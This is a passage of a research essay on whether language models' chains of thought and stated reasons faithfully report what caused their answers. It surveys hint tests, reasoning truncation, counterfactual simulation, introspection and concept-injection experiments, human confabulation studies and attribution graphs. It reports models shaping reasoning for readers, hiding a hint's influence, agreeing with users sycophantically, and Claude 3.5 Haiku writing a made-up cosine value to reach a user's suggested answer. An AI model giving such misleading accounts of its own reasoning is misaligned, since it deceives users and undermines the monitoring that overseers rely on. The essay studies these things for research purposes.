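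Mehta ran a test like this by telling models that researchers were monitoring and logging their reasoning. The models mentioned hints in 21.8% of trials, compared with 20.7% without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the view that models shape their reasoning for a reader, because they may have done so in both conditions.

A tie between two readings on hint tests is therefore only underdetermination, since another kind of test can break it. If two readings gave the same probability to every possible observation, no evidence could change the odds between them. Quine claimed this was true of his rival translation manuals, but it isn't true of the justification and presentation readings, which predict different results when the audience changes.

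### Cutting and altering the reasoning text

The second design edits the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, whereas hint tests change the prompt and examine what the model writes. Lanham and colleagues introduced several versions of the second design in 2023. They cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not needed the original text. The effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

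Models sometimes make errors in their own reasoning text, which allows a similar test without a researcher changing the text. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gave a triangle's longest side as 16 when it should have been 13, and later added "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without correcting the earlier figure. Its final answer can't have come from the steps exactly as written.

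Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used the cutting test to find out when a model has settled on its answer. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at various points in their reasoning and forced them to choose an option immediately. They also gave the text up to each point to a monitor, another model used to identify which answer, if any, the text had reached. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the final one from early on, well before the monitor could identify it. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in such cases performative.

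The measure is the difference in how quickly the forced answers and the monitor's verdicts became more accurate as the text went on. A difference near zero means that the two improved together. For R1, it was 0.505 on the easier MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.334 and 0.185, a much smaller gap between easy and hard questions.

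On the hard questions, R1's reasoning seems to have helped it reach the answer, which supports the working reading. On the easy ones, text written after the answer was fixed could be justification, an imitation of someone thinking aloud, or a real check. A person who is confident that 17 × 6 is 102 may still work it out again to make sure. Boppana and colleagues found that remarks about backtracking or sudden realisations came almost entirely in responses where the model's confidence changed a lot, so at least some of these remarks seem to reflect real uncertainty.

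Forcing an answer partway through the reasoning shows what the model would say at that point. Du and colleagues instead measure a step's advantage with repeated runs that let the model continue reasoning. The two tests can give different results. A model that reliably works out a long sum may reach the same total from almost any starting point, so each step has a low advantage, but it may be unable to give the total if stopped halfway.

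They combined their method with a hint in a test of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They gave the model 100 descriptions of everyday conflicts in which most readers had blamed the author, and asked for its verdict. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that made a lasting difference to the answer. When the prompt suggested that the author was not to blame, the figure fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In most cases the hint had almost determined the answer before the model wrote anything, so a step that mentioned the hint might be true but wouldn't have helped to produce the verdict.

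To test whether a reader can tell which steps matter, they also asked other language models to pick out the important steps in solutions to mathematics problems. Fewer than 2% of the steps in these solutions made a clear difference. Even the best judge reached only about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on correct solutions. If a trained judge can't find the important steps in a correct solution, a lender who reads one and finds it sensible probably can't either.

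This design is good at separating working from justification, because it measures the text's effect on the answer. It can't show whether the text is a report, since a report need not have affected the answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* recommends thinking of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad for planning and memory than as a story about the model's reasoning. That description fits the hard science questions better than the easy exam questions, where the model had little use for a scratchpad.

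### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A stated reason can also serve as a prediction. If the lender's model refused the applicant because her debt payments were too high, it should be more likely to approve her once she has paid off her debts. The third design tests such predictions.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a second language model, called the simulator, to predict how the first model would answer a changed version of a question. The simulator saw the original question, the first model's answer to it, and the changed question. It made the prediction first with the first model's reasoning and then without it. Hase and Potts measured how informative the reasoning was by how much it improved the simulator's accuracy.

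Hase and Potts also trained models to write reasoning that helped the simulator. In one example, a woman had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The prompt asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and ended with the user's opinion that it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user, but said the opposite when that last line was missing. Before training, it explained that eating the donut was a minor matter. Its reasoning noted the user's opinion but never suggested that the opinion had affected the answer. Hase and Potts wrongly say that the text didn't mention the opinion at all. After training, the model wrote that eating the donut would normally be unacceptable, added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer.

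On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the simulator's detection rate for influential hints from 12% to 87%. The simulator wrongly detected an influence less than 3% of the time. This low rate of false alarms matters because a model could easily learn to say that every hint influenced its answer. After training, the text seems to depend on whether the hint did influence the answer, as a report should.

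This ability was narrow, though. Training did little for hints against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B-A22B's score, which combines detections with false alarms, rose from 34% to 72% for hints that favoured an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. With more ordinary changes to the question, the reasoning's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one set of questions and to 3 on another. On two other sets, the simulator improved only because the model's answers had become more predictable. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than to explain their answers in general.

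The sentence about adjusting the response could also be part of how the model decides. It comes before the answer, and a model that has written it will probably go on to agree with the user. In that case, the sentence would be closer to a decision than a report, even though it gives the simulator exactly the information it needs. Deleting the sentence and letting the model finish would help show which it is.

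*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that starts with the stated reason. The researcher changes the factor that the reasoning text presented as decisive, then asks the model again. The reasoning counts as faithful if both answers fit what it implied. This test can reveal false claims, but not causes that the text leaves out. The hint test complements it by starting with a factor the researcher chose, so it can reveal such omissions.

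In the loan example, we could reduce the applicant's debt payments from $1,900 a month to $400. An approval would support the explanation that her debts led to the refusal. Another refusal would count against it but wouldn't refute it, because her debts and her district might each have been enough for a refusal. If so, the explanation was true but incomplete, and each factor would look irrelevant when changed alone because the decision would stay the same.

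An approval wouldn't show that the explanation was a report either, because the model might cite debts for every refusal. We would also need applicants who had heavy debts but whom the model had refused for another reason, such as a short time in their jobs. For these applicants, a report should cite the short time in the job, while a justification could still cite the debts. The third design can therefore separate report from justification only if the researcher already has independent evidence of what caused each refusal.

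Pres and colleagues want developers to train models for this kind of consistency. They point out that training can change a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour, or its behaviour to fit its descriptions. If the lender's developers changed the behaviour, the model might start to refuse people over their debts partly because it had given debt as its reason. Its explanations would pass the test, but they would be more like policies it follows than reports of what it had been doing.

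### When reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Hint tests and prediction tests both depend on a person or another model reading the reasoning text correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning an observer can learn less from it about what the model is doing.

A decline of this kind could happen in several ways. If a model relies less on written steps, cutting them out should change fewer of its answers. If it still relies on them but words them so that readers can't follow, as o3 sometimes did, cutting them out should change as many answers as before. If it writes clearly but leaves out more of what influences it, it would acknowledge fewer of the planted hints that changed its answers.

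## Whether a model knows its own states better than an observer does

When someone explains why she turned down a job, we usually assume she knows her reasons better than we do. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks. Without it, a language model's explanation of why it refused a loan would be no better evidence of its reasons than an explanation from any competent person who had read the file. For about fifty years, psychologists have tested whether people have privileged access to their reasons, and researchers now run similar tests on models.

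### How well people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known case against people's privileged access to their own minds in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, an article on a psychology website, describes one of their experiments. Researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked passers-by in a shopping mall to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked why.

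Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often don't consult any memory of how they made it. They work out what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way and give that as their reason. When the real cause is noticeable and plausible, they name it correctly, but only because their general theory happens to fit. An outsider with the same theory should then give the same explanation, and Nisbett and Wilson reported that observers who hadn't taken part in an experiment explained the results much as the participants had.

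People can also fail to notice the change that needs explaining. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who felt free to refuse usually moved towards the view they had defended. But when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinion.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues found a more dramatic failure, which they called choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the experiment. People saw pairs of photographs of women, picked the more attractive face, and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. People missed 87% of the switches at the time and still hadn't detected 70%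 after the experiment. Some praised features that only the rejected face had.

According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, their explanations of the switched photographs also didn't differ significantly from ordinary explanations in how certain, specific or emotional they were. So a listener can't tell from the wording whether someone made the choice she is explaining. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they sometimes detect a switch without reporting it.

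Confabulation is a sincere-seeming explanation produced without access to what it describes. Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, provides a clear example. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues showed a picture of a chicken claw to the half of one patient's brain that controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that produced this explanation had received no information about the snow.

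The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that healthy people do something similar all the time. On his view, we work out our own beliefs and motives by interpreting ourselves in the same way we interpret other people. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, calls this interpretation "turned inward". We have more evidence than an observer does, because we can also use our inner speech and mental images. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben disagreed about why Helen gave money to a hospital. If Carruthers is right, Helen has to interpret her motives too. She may remember what she was thinking when she wrote the cheque, but that memory might also fit both accounts.

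### A defence of human self-knowledge

Recent experiments suggest that people know some of their reasons rather well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between rental homes or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then asked people how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as looking at only one attribute.

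For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of weights, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Some people scored well because they had used a single attribute and said so, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used.

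Good general theories about choosing a home could in principle explain these results. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about how the participant had made them. The participants still described their own choices more accurately than these observers did, which is good evidence of privileged access.

These findings conflict with the stocking experiment less than they seem to. Nobody thinks that being on the right is a reason to buy stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection should be about in this case. One way to develop this idea is to suppose that the last pair felt softer to a shopper because of its position, and that she chose it because it felt softer. If she gave softness as her reason, she would be right, even though she knew nothing about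 the effect of position.

This defence doesn't help with choice blindness or the split-brain patient, because in those cases people explained choices they hadn't made or whose cause they couldn't have known. The most reasonable conclusion is that people can often say how much weight they gave to considerations they deliberately compared, but that they also produce explanations when they don't have this knowledge, and don't notice the difference.

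### Five requirements for a self-report

Researchers who test models disagree about what counts as introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four requirements: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Other researchers emphasise privileged access.

| Requirement | What it demands | An answer that fails it |
|---|---|---|
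| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge that it doesn't have |
| Causal grounding | If the state had been different, the description would have been different too | A model correctly calls itself a transformer because training taught it to say so |
| Internality | The state influences the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A model notices that its last few replies all mention the sea and infers that it has an obsession |
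| Privileged access | An observer who has only the model's inputs and outputs can't reliably work out the same thing | A model infers its sampling temperature from the style of its own sentence |
| Second-order representation | The network represents the state as a state of its own, and the description comes from that representation | An experimenter stimulates the network to produce "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word |

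Comșa and Shanahan accepted the temperature example as a minimal form of introspection. Song and colleagues later tested it more thoroughly, as Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as well, so the first model was doing what any reader could do.

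Privileged access is harder to define for a model than for a person, because anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all of its activations or rerun it. Song and colleagues therefore say that a model introspects only if its answer is more reliable than any answer a third party could get with the same amount of compute or less.

A report of an operative reason doesn't need to meet all five requirements, but it must meet accuracy and causal grounding, which correspond closely to the truth and dependence conditions for a report. Without internality, the model's statement can still be a report, but only one based on public evidence. Privileged access matters to someone deciding whether to ask the model or examine the decision herself, but an explanation can be true even if an observer could also have given it.

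Second-order representation isn't necessary either. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's size exceeds a threshold. The rule could reliably detect tampering without representing anything as a state of its own. They're right that this isn't introspection in the strong sense that interests them, but an engineer could still rely on the message.

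However, when a model reports why it made a decision, the report has to depend on what affected the decision, not just on what was in the file. The lender's model will probably represent an applicant's heavy debts whether or not they affect its decision, so an explanation based only on that representation could easily be wrong.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues introduced an influential test of privileged access in 2024. They trained a model to predict properties of the answers it would give to various prompts, and trained a second model on the same information about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. Singh and colleagues accept this as evidence of privileged access, but point out that the model might have simulated its own answer. For example, a model asked for the second letter of the animal it would name could internally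 produce "elephant" and then give "l", which requires no knowledge of why it would name that animal.

Simulation could still help a model explain itself. The lender's model could simulate its decision about an applicant with the same income but no debts. If the simulated decision was an approval, the model would have evidence that the debts had mattered. But the lender could get the same evidence more reliably by running the model on the changed application.

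The advantage also mostly disappears in some tests. Song and colleagues asked models about language, including whether sentences were grammatical, and compared their answers with the probabilities the same models gave to the sentences. If a model can inspect its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. According to Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a model's answers matched a very similar model's probabilities nearly as well as they matched its own, so similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage.

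This is compatible with Binder's result, because his team trained its models for the task and asked about different behaviour. But it shows why the choice of observer matters. A model may outperform an unrelated observer just because the observer is less similar to it, much as a stranger might explain a woman's tastes less well than her twin could.

Even a test based on a model's activations can have this problem. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model, showed the model some sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. It did well above chance. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the model's initial vectors for the words, before any layer had processed them. When they divided the activations in an arbitrary way that didn't correspond to the sentences'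 meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the more common label.

The same group had also reported that models could control their activations. Aoki and colleagues tested this by having models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score calculated from their activations. Because the sentence never changed, the models couldn't raise the score by writing different text. Four models showed only small effects, which were inconsistent across settings.

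### Reporting the weights behind decisions

In the experiments most relevant to stated reasons, researchers ask a model how much each consideration counts in its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues published the first of these in 2025. They invented 100 characters and gave each random preferences about one kind of thing, such as refrigerators or holidays. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on thousands of choices that followed those preferences, without stating the preferences.

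In the version that Atkinson and colleagues use, a character gives each option a score

U = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range, and *p*ᵢ is a weight between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher score. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who is choosing a washing machine. Suppose his weight is −100 for price and −40 for noise, prices run from $400 to $900, and noise runs from 40 to 80 decibels.

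| | Price | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | $500 | 70 decibels | −100 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.75 = −50 |
| Machine B | $600 | 46 decibels | −100 × 0.4 − 40 × 0.15 = −46 |

A model that has learned these preferences will choose B. If it then reports weights of −100 for price and −40 for noise, it has described its preferences exactly.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned the preferences well. The weights Plunkett's team calculated from their choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their choices, the team asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters the training hadn't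 covered. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before the experiment.

General knowledge of what people like can't explain these results, because the preferences were random. Plunkett's team checked this by asking the original models, whose answers barely correlated with the trained models' weights. A more plausible alternative, which the team acknowledged, is that training on the choices also taught the models facts about the characters, such as that Gregor cares a lot about price. When asked, a model might retrieve the fact without examining how it decides, as someone might know that she is impatient without noticing each time she loses her temper.

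Accurate weights alone don't identify the reason for a particular choice, as the washing machine example shows. Price has the largest weight, but B is the more expensive machine. The model chose B because it was quieter, which added 24 points to its score, while A's lower price added 20 to A's. The explanation "I chose B mainly because of the price" would cite the model's strongest preference but give the wrong reason. The model could work out the right reason from the weights and the two descriptions, but so could any observer who had them.

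### Where decisions and reports share a cause

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside a model to test whether accurate reports have the same source as the decisions they describe. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, only on choices. After 1,000 steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore learned to choose correctly first, and later learned to report how it was choosing without being trained to.

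They then trained the model from each of these two stages on new characters, one at a time. This gave them 32 pairs of models that chose almost equally well but differed greatly in how accurately they reported their preferences. For each model, they estimated how much each component of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. They measured the similarity between the two sets of contributions on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

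The components' locations followed a similar pattern. In accurate reporters, contributions to both reports and choices peaked at layer 38 of 64. In inaccurate reporters, the contribution to reports also peaked there, but the contribution to choices peaked 11 layers later. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be available early enough in the network for the existing speech mechanisms to use it.

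This is the best evidence so far that a model's accurate description of its preferences can be caused by those preferences. But the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, and some accurate reporters scored low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true answers that don't come from the preferences behind its choices. Their method therefore can't show whether a particular model with a low score is reporting its preferences or confabulating.

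It also concerns lasting preferences rather than individual decisions. A stored preference could cause both a model's choice of washing machine and its statement, in another conversation, that noise matters. If something else interfered with one choice, such as a hint in the prompt, the stored preference would stay the same, and the statement might too. The applicant whom the lender refused wants to know about one decision, which the model's usual policy might not have determined.

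### Noticing an injected concept

The main experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* examined a single moment of processing using concept injection, which means adding a vector that represents a concept to a network's activations. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was about to talk about that word and subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its mind and asked whether it noticed one.

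At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The model had to say that it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes". In another version, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. It still succeeded 18% of the time, even though it could now mention the injected concept without claiming to notice it. This suggests that the model wasn't claiming to notice the concept just because the injection made it more likely to talk about it.

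The ability is fragile. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised an injection. Lindsey also warns that the models may have made up many of the details, such as how intense the thought felt.

Singh and colleagues think the models may be detecting only that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations alone but began the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. They couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models this way, so they used Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public. Both models detected injections as Claude had, but they also often described the strange prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues gave the models a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance and mostly answered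 that there had been an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This shows that these models don't reliably know where an unusual state came from, but it is weaker evidence that they know nothing about the state itself. A prompt about being obsessed with sushi presumably does change a model's activations, and a model that says something has put sushi in its mind is wrong about the source but close to right about the content. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor of internal states could fail to detect where those states come from, but they argue that success in the original experiment doesn't show that a model has such a monitor.

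Lederman and Mahowald raised a different objection in 2026, according to Singh and colleagues. They argued that models detect that something has happened but can't reliably identify which concept the experimenter injected, and often guess a common word instead. This objection matters more for stated reasons, because a model that can detect an unusual influence but not identify it can't accurately report what influenced it. Lindsey's 20% figure does include correct identification, so Claude Opus 4.1 seems able to identify the concept at least some of the time.

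### How models detect an injection

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) traced some of the components involved. The researchers gave a model ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't use anything it had already written. A general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help it choose among ten positions either.

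Random guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. Across several ways of labelling the tokens, Qwen3-4B averaged 54%, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%. These figures are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general, because the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, the models did worse than chance, so they weren't just detecting a large change in an activation.

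Zou and colleagues found that two groups of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, do different jobs in this task. "Gate heads" affect whether the model reports a change. When the researchers replaced the outputs of 32 gate heads with their outputs from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. "Router heads", only one or two in each model, help select the position. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at a second position, the model usually named the second position.

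These models could often identify where the change was, not just detect that something had changed. That answers part of Singh and colleagues' criticism, but not Lederman and Mahowald's, because the task didn't require the models to identify the injected concept. Zou and colleagues also define "introspection" differently from Singh and colleagues. They count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the answer is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words, whereas Singh and colleagues want evidence that the network represents its own states as such. Zou and colleagues' standard is demanding enough for someone who wants a reliable report.

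### Why noticing a thought isn't giving a reason

A model that reports "I notice a thought about bread" has described something in its activations, but not any influence of bread on a decision. In most injection experiments, the only decision the model could explain is its answer to the question about injected thoughts.

One of Lindsey's other experiments comes closer. He showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply. When he asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word, Claude was more likely to say it had meant it. Injecting the concept later, during the question about its intentions, didn't have a similar effect.

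Sarkar argued that a model can't explain an earlier output after the fact if it has no access to the computation behind it. Here, the model's answer about its intention depended on its activations before the word appeared, so the model had and used at least some information about the earlier computation.

But when Claude accepted the word as its own, it also confabulated an explanation of why bread had come to mind. The real explanation was that Lindsey had written the word and injected the concept. Like the people who justified choosing a face they had rejected, the model defended an output it hadn't chosen. Its claim to have intended the word was false but depended on its earlier activations. Evidence that one part of a reply is grounded in this way doesn't extend to the rest of it.

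A test of a model's stated reasons would have to vary what led to a decision while keeping the decision the same, and check whether the stated reason changed to match. It would also need a control. A researcher could take an application that the lender's model was already refusing because of debts, and strengthen the network's representation of the applicant's district by too little to affect the decision. The model should still cite the debts if it reports its operative reason, but it might mention the district if it only detects which representations are active.

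Training might help models to pass such tests. In October 2026, Geiping reported training models to answer questions about their own internal states. Some large models send each token through a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and one of his questions is which expert ranked highest in a certain layer for the word "cat". With 256 experts in a layer, a model is very unlikely to guess correctly. He calls this ability proprioception, after the sense that tells people where their limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because the questions have definite answers that researchers can check.

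A loan applicant can't do anything with an expert's number, however accurate, because it isn't a reason for or against lending her money. To train a model to name its operative reasons in the same way, developers would need a set of decisions whose operative reasons they already knew. Plunkett's team had such a set only because they had instilled the preferences themselves and could calculate the weights from the models' choices.

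## What evidence from inside the network can show

A researcher who doubts a model's explanation can try to trace the computation that led to the output and compare it with the stated reason. If she succeeded, that might seem to settle the dispute between readings. Researchers have tried two main methods. One maps the steps behind a single output and tests the map by changing a step. The other translates the network's activations into English.

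### Tracing a single answer

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature promoted other features and the final output. They drew the result as an attribution graph, with points for features and arrows for the effects of one feature on another. They then removed whatever contributed little and grouped similar features by hand.

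Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised the whole phrase, or it might have taken two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to have used a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps.

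The graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because it describes the imitation. To test it, the researchers changed activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something else. To find the features for California, they ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

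This is good evidence that Haiku hadn't only memorised the sentence. An explanation that gave Texas as the intermediate step would be true but would leave out the shortcut. As with 36 + 59, the graph covers the answer but not the explanation.

### Working backwards from a hint

In another case, the researchers traced a line of Haiku's written reasoning. They asked it for floor(5 × cos(23423)), which is five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down to a whole number. In the prompt, the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine without a tool. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5, and answered 4. The value 0.8 is wrong whether the angle is in radians (about 0.76) or degrees (about 0.92).

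The graph for this step led back to the user's 4. Haiku had combined the 4 with the 5 it was about to multiply by to get the value that would produce the user's answer. If this account is right, a user who claimed to have got 3 should have seen a cosine of 0.6. When the researchers left out the hint, Haiku still stated a value for the cosine, but they found no sign that it had calculated one. When they gave it a problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out, the graph showed it finding the root, as it had stated in its reasoning.

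A hint test shows that a hint changed the answer, but not how. This graph traced the hint's influence to one line of the reasoning. That line reads like the result of a calculation, but the graph is strong evidence that it doesn't report one. The network already favoured 4 and wrote a step that supported it, as the justification reading predicts. The next line, which multiplies 0.8 by 5, could still be a real calculation, because by then Haiku could read the 0.8 in its own text. So different lines of one chain of thought may need different readings.

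The graph also fits imitation, since a student who has looked up an answer at the back of the book may work backwards too and then write out the steps in the usual order. It fits presentation as well, if Haiku was trying to agree with the user. To test whether it was, a researcher could attribute the 4 to a faulty calculator instead of the user.

### The limits of the substitute model

Ameisen and colleagues explain that the second network imitates Haiku's multi-layer perceptrons but not its attention layers. They copy Haiku's attention patterns for each prompt and treat them as fixed, so their graph can show that information passed from the hint to the line about the cosine, but not why Haiku attended to the hint. Where the second network differs from Haiku, they add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference.

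Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased sample. These limits matter most when a graph seems to show that something had no influence. If the lender's graph contained no features for the applicant's district, the district might still have affected the refusal through the attention patterns or an error node.

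Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the substitute to the animals biologists study in place of other species. An explanation of the substitute is true of the original only if the two work alike, and matching outputs don't guarantee that. They accept that interventions reduce the problem, because Haiku itself answered "Sacramento", and a poor substitute would tend to predict changes that didn't happen. But the features the researchers altered still came from the substitute.

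A successful intervention also has a limited scope. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that refuse harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer carries the relevant information. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the researchers found the only mechanism, or that the mechanism would work the same way on new prompts.

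### How many explanations fit one network

Even when every intervention has the effect an explanation predicts, other explanations may predict the same effects. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that passed such tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one is 1.

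There are several ways to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for A without B and for B without A, then see whether either is true. The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate values.

| A | B | First method: at least one | First method: not both | Second method: A without B | Second method: B without A | XOR |
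|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step so that the steps fitted together.

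The second search started with a method and looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. It tested each candidate by copying those neurons' activations from one run into another. Suppose certain neurons hold "at least one". We run the network on 0 and 0, but copy in those neurons' activations from a run on 1 and 0. The first method then predicts an output of 1, even though both inputs are 0. A candidate passes if every such swap has the effect the method predicts.

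The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The second search considered only two methods. Of the possible ways to locate them in the network, 159 passed every test, including some for each method. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

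Some of these explanations may not be real rivals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same method in different neurons, but a network could carry out the same step twice. And a circuit that can compute XOR on its own may do little in the full network. The second search is harder to dismiss, because its tests altered the working network and still supported both methods.

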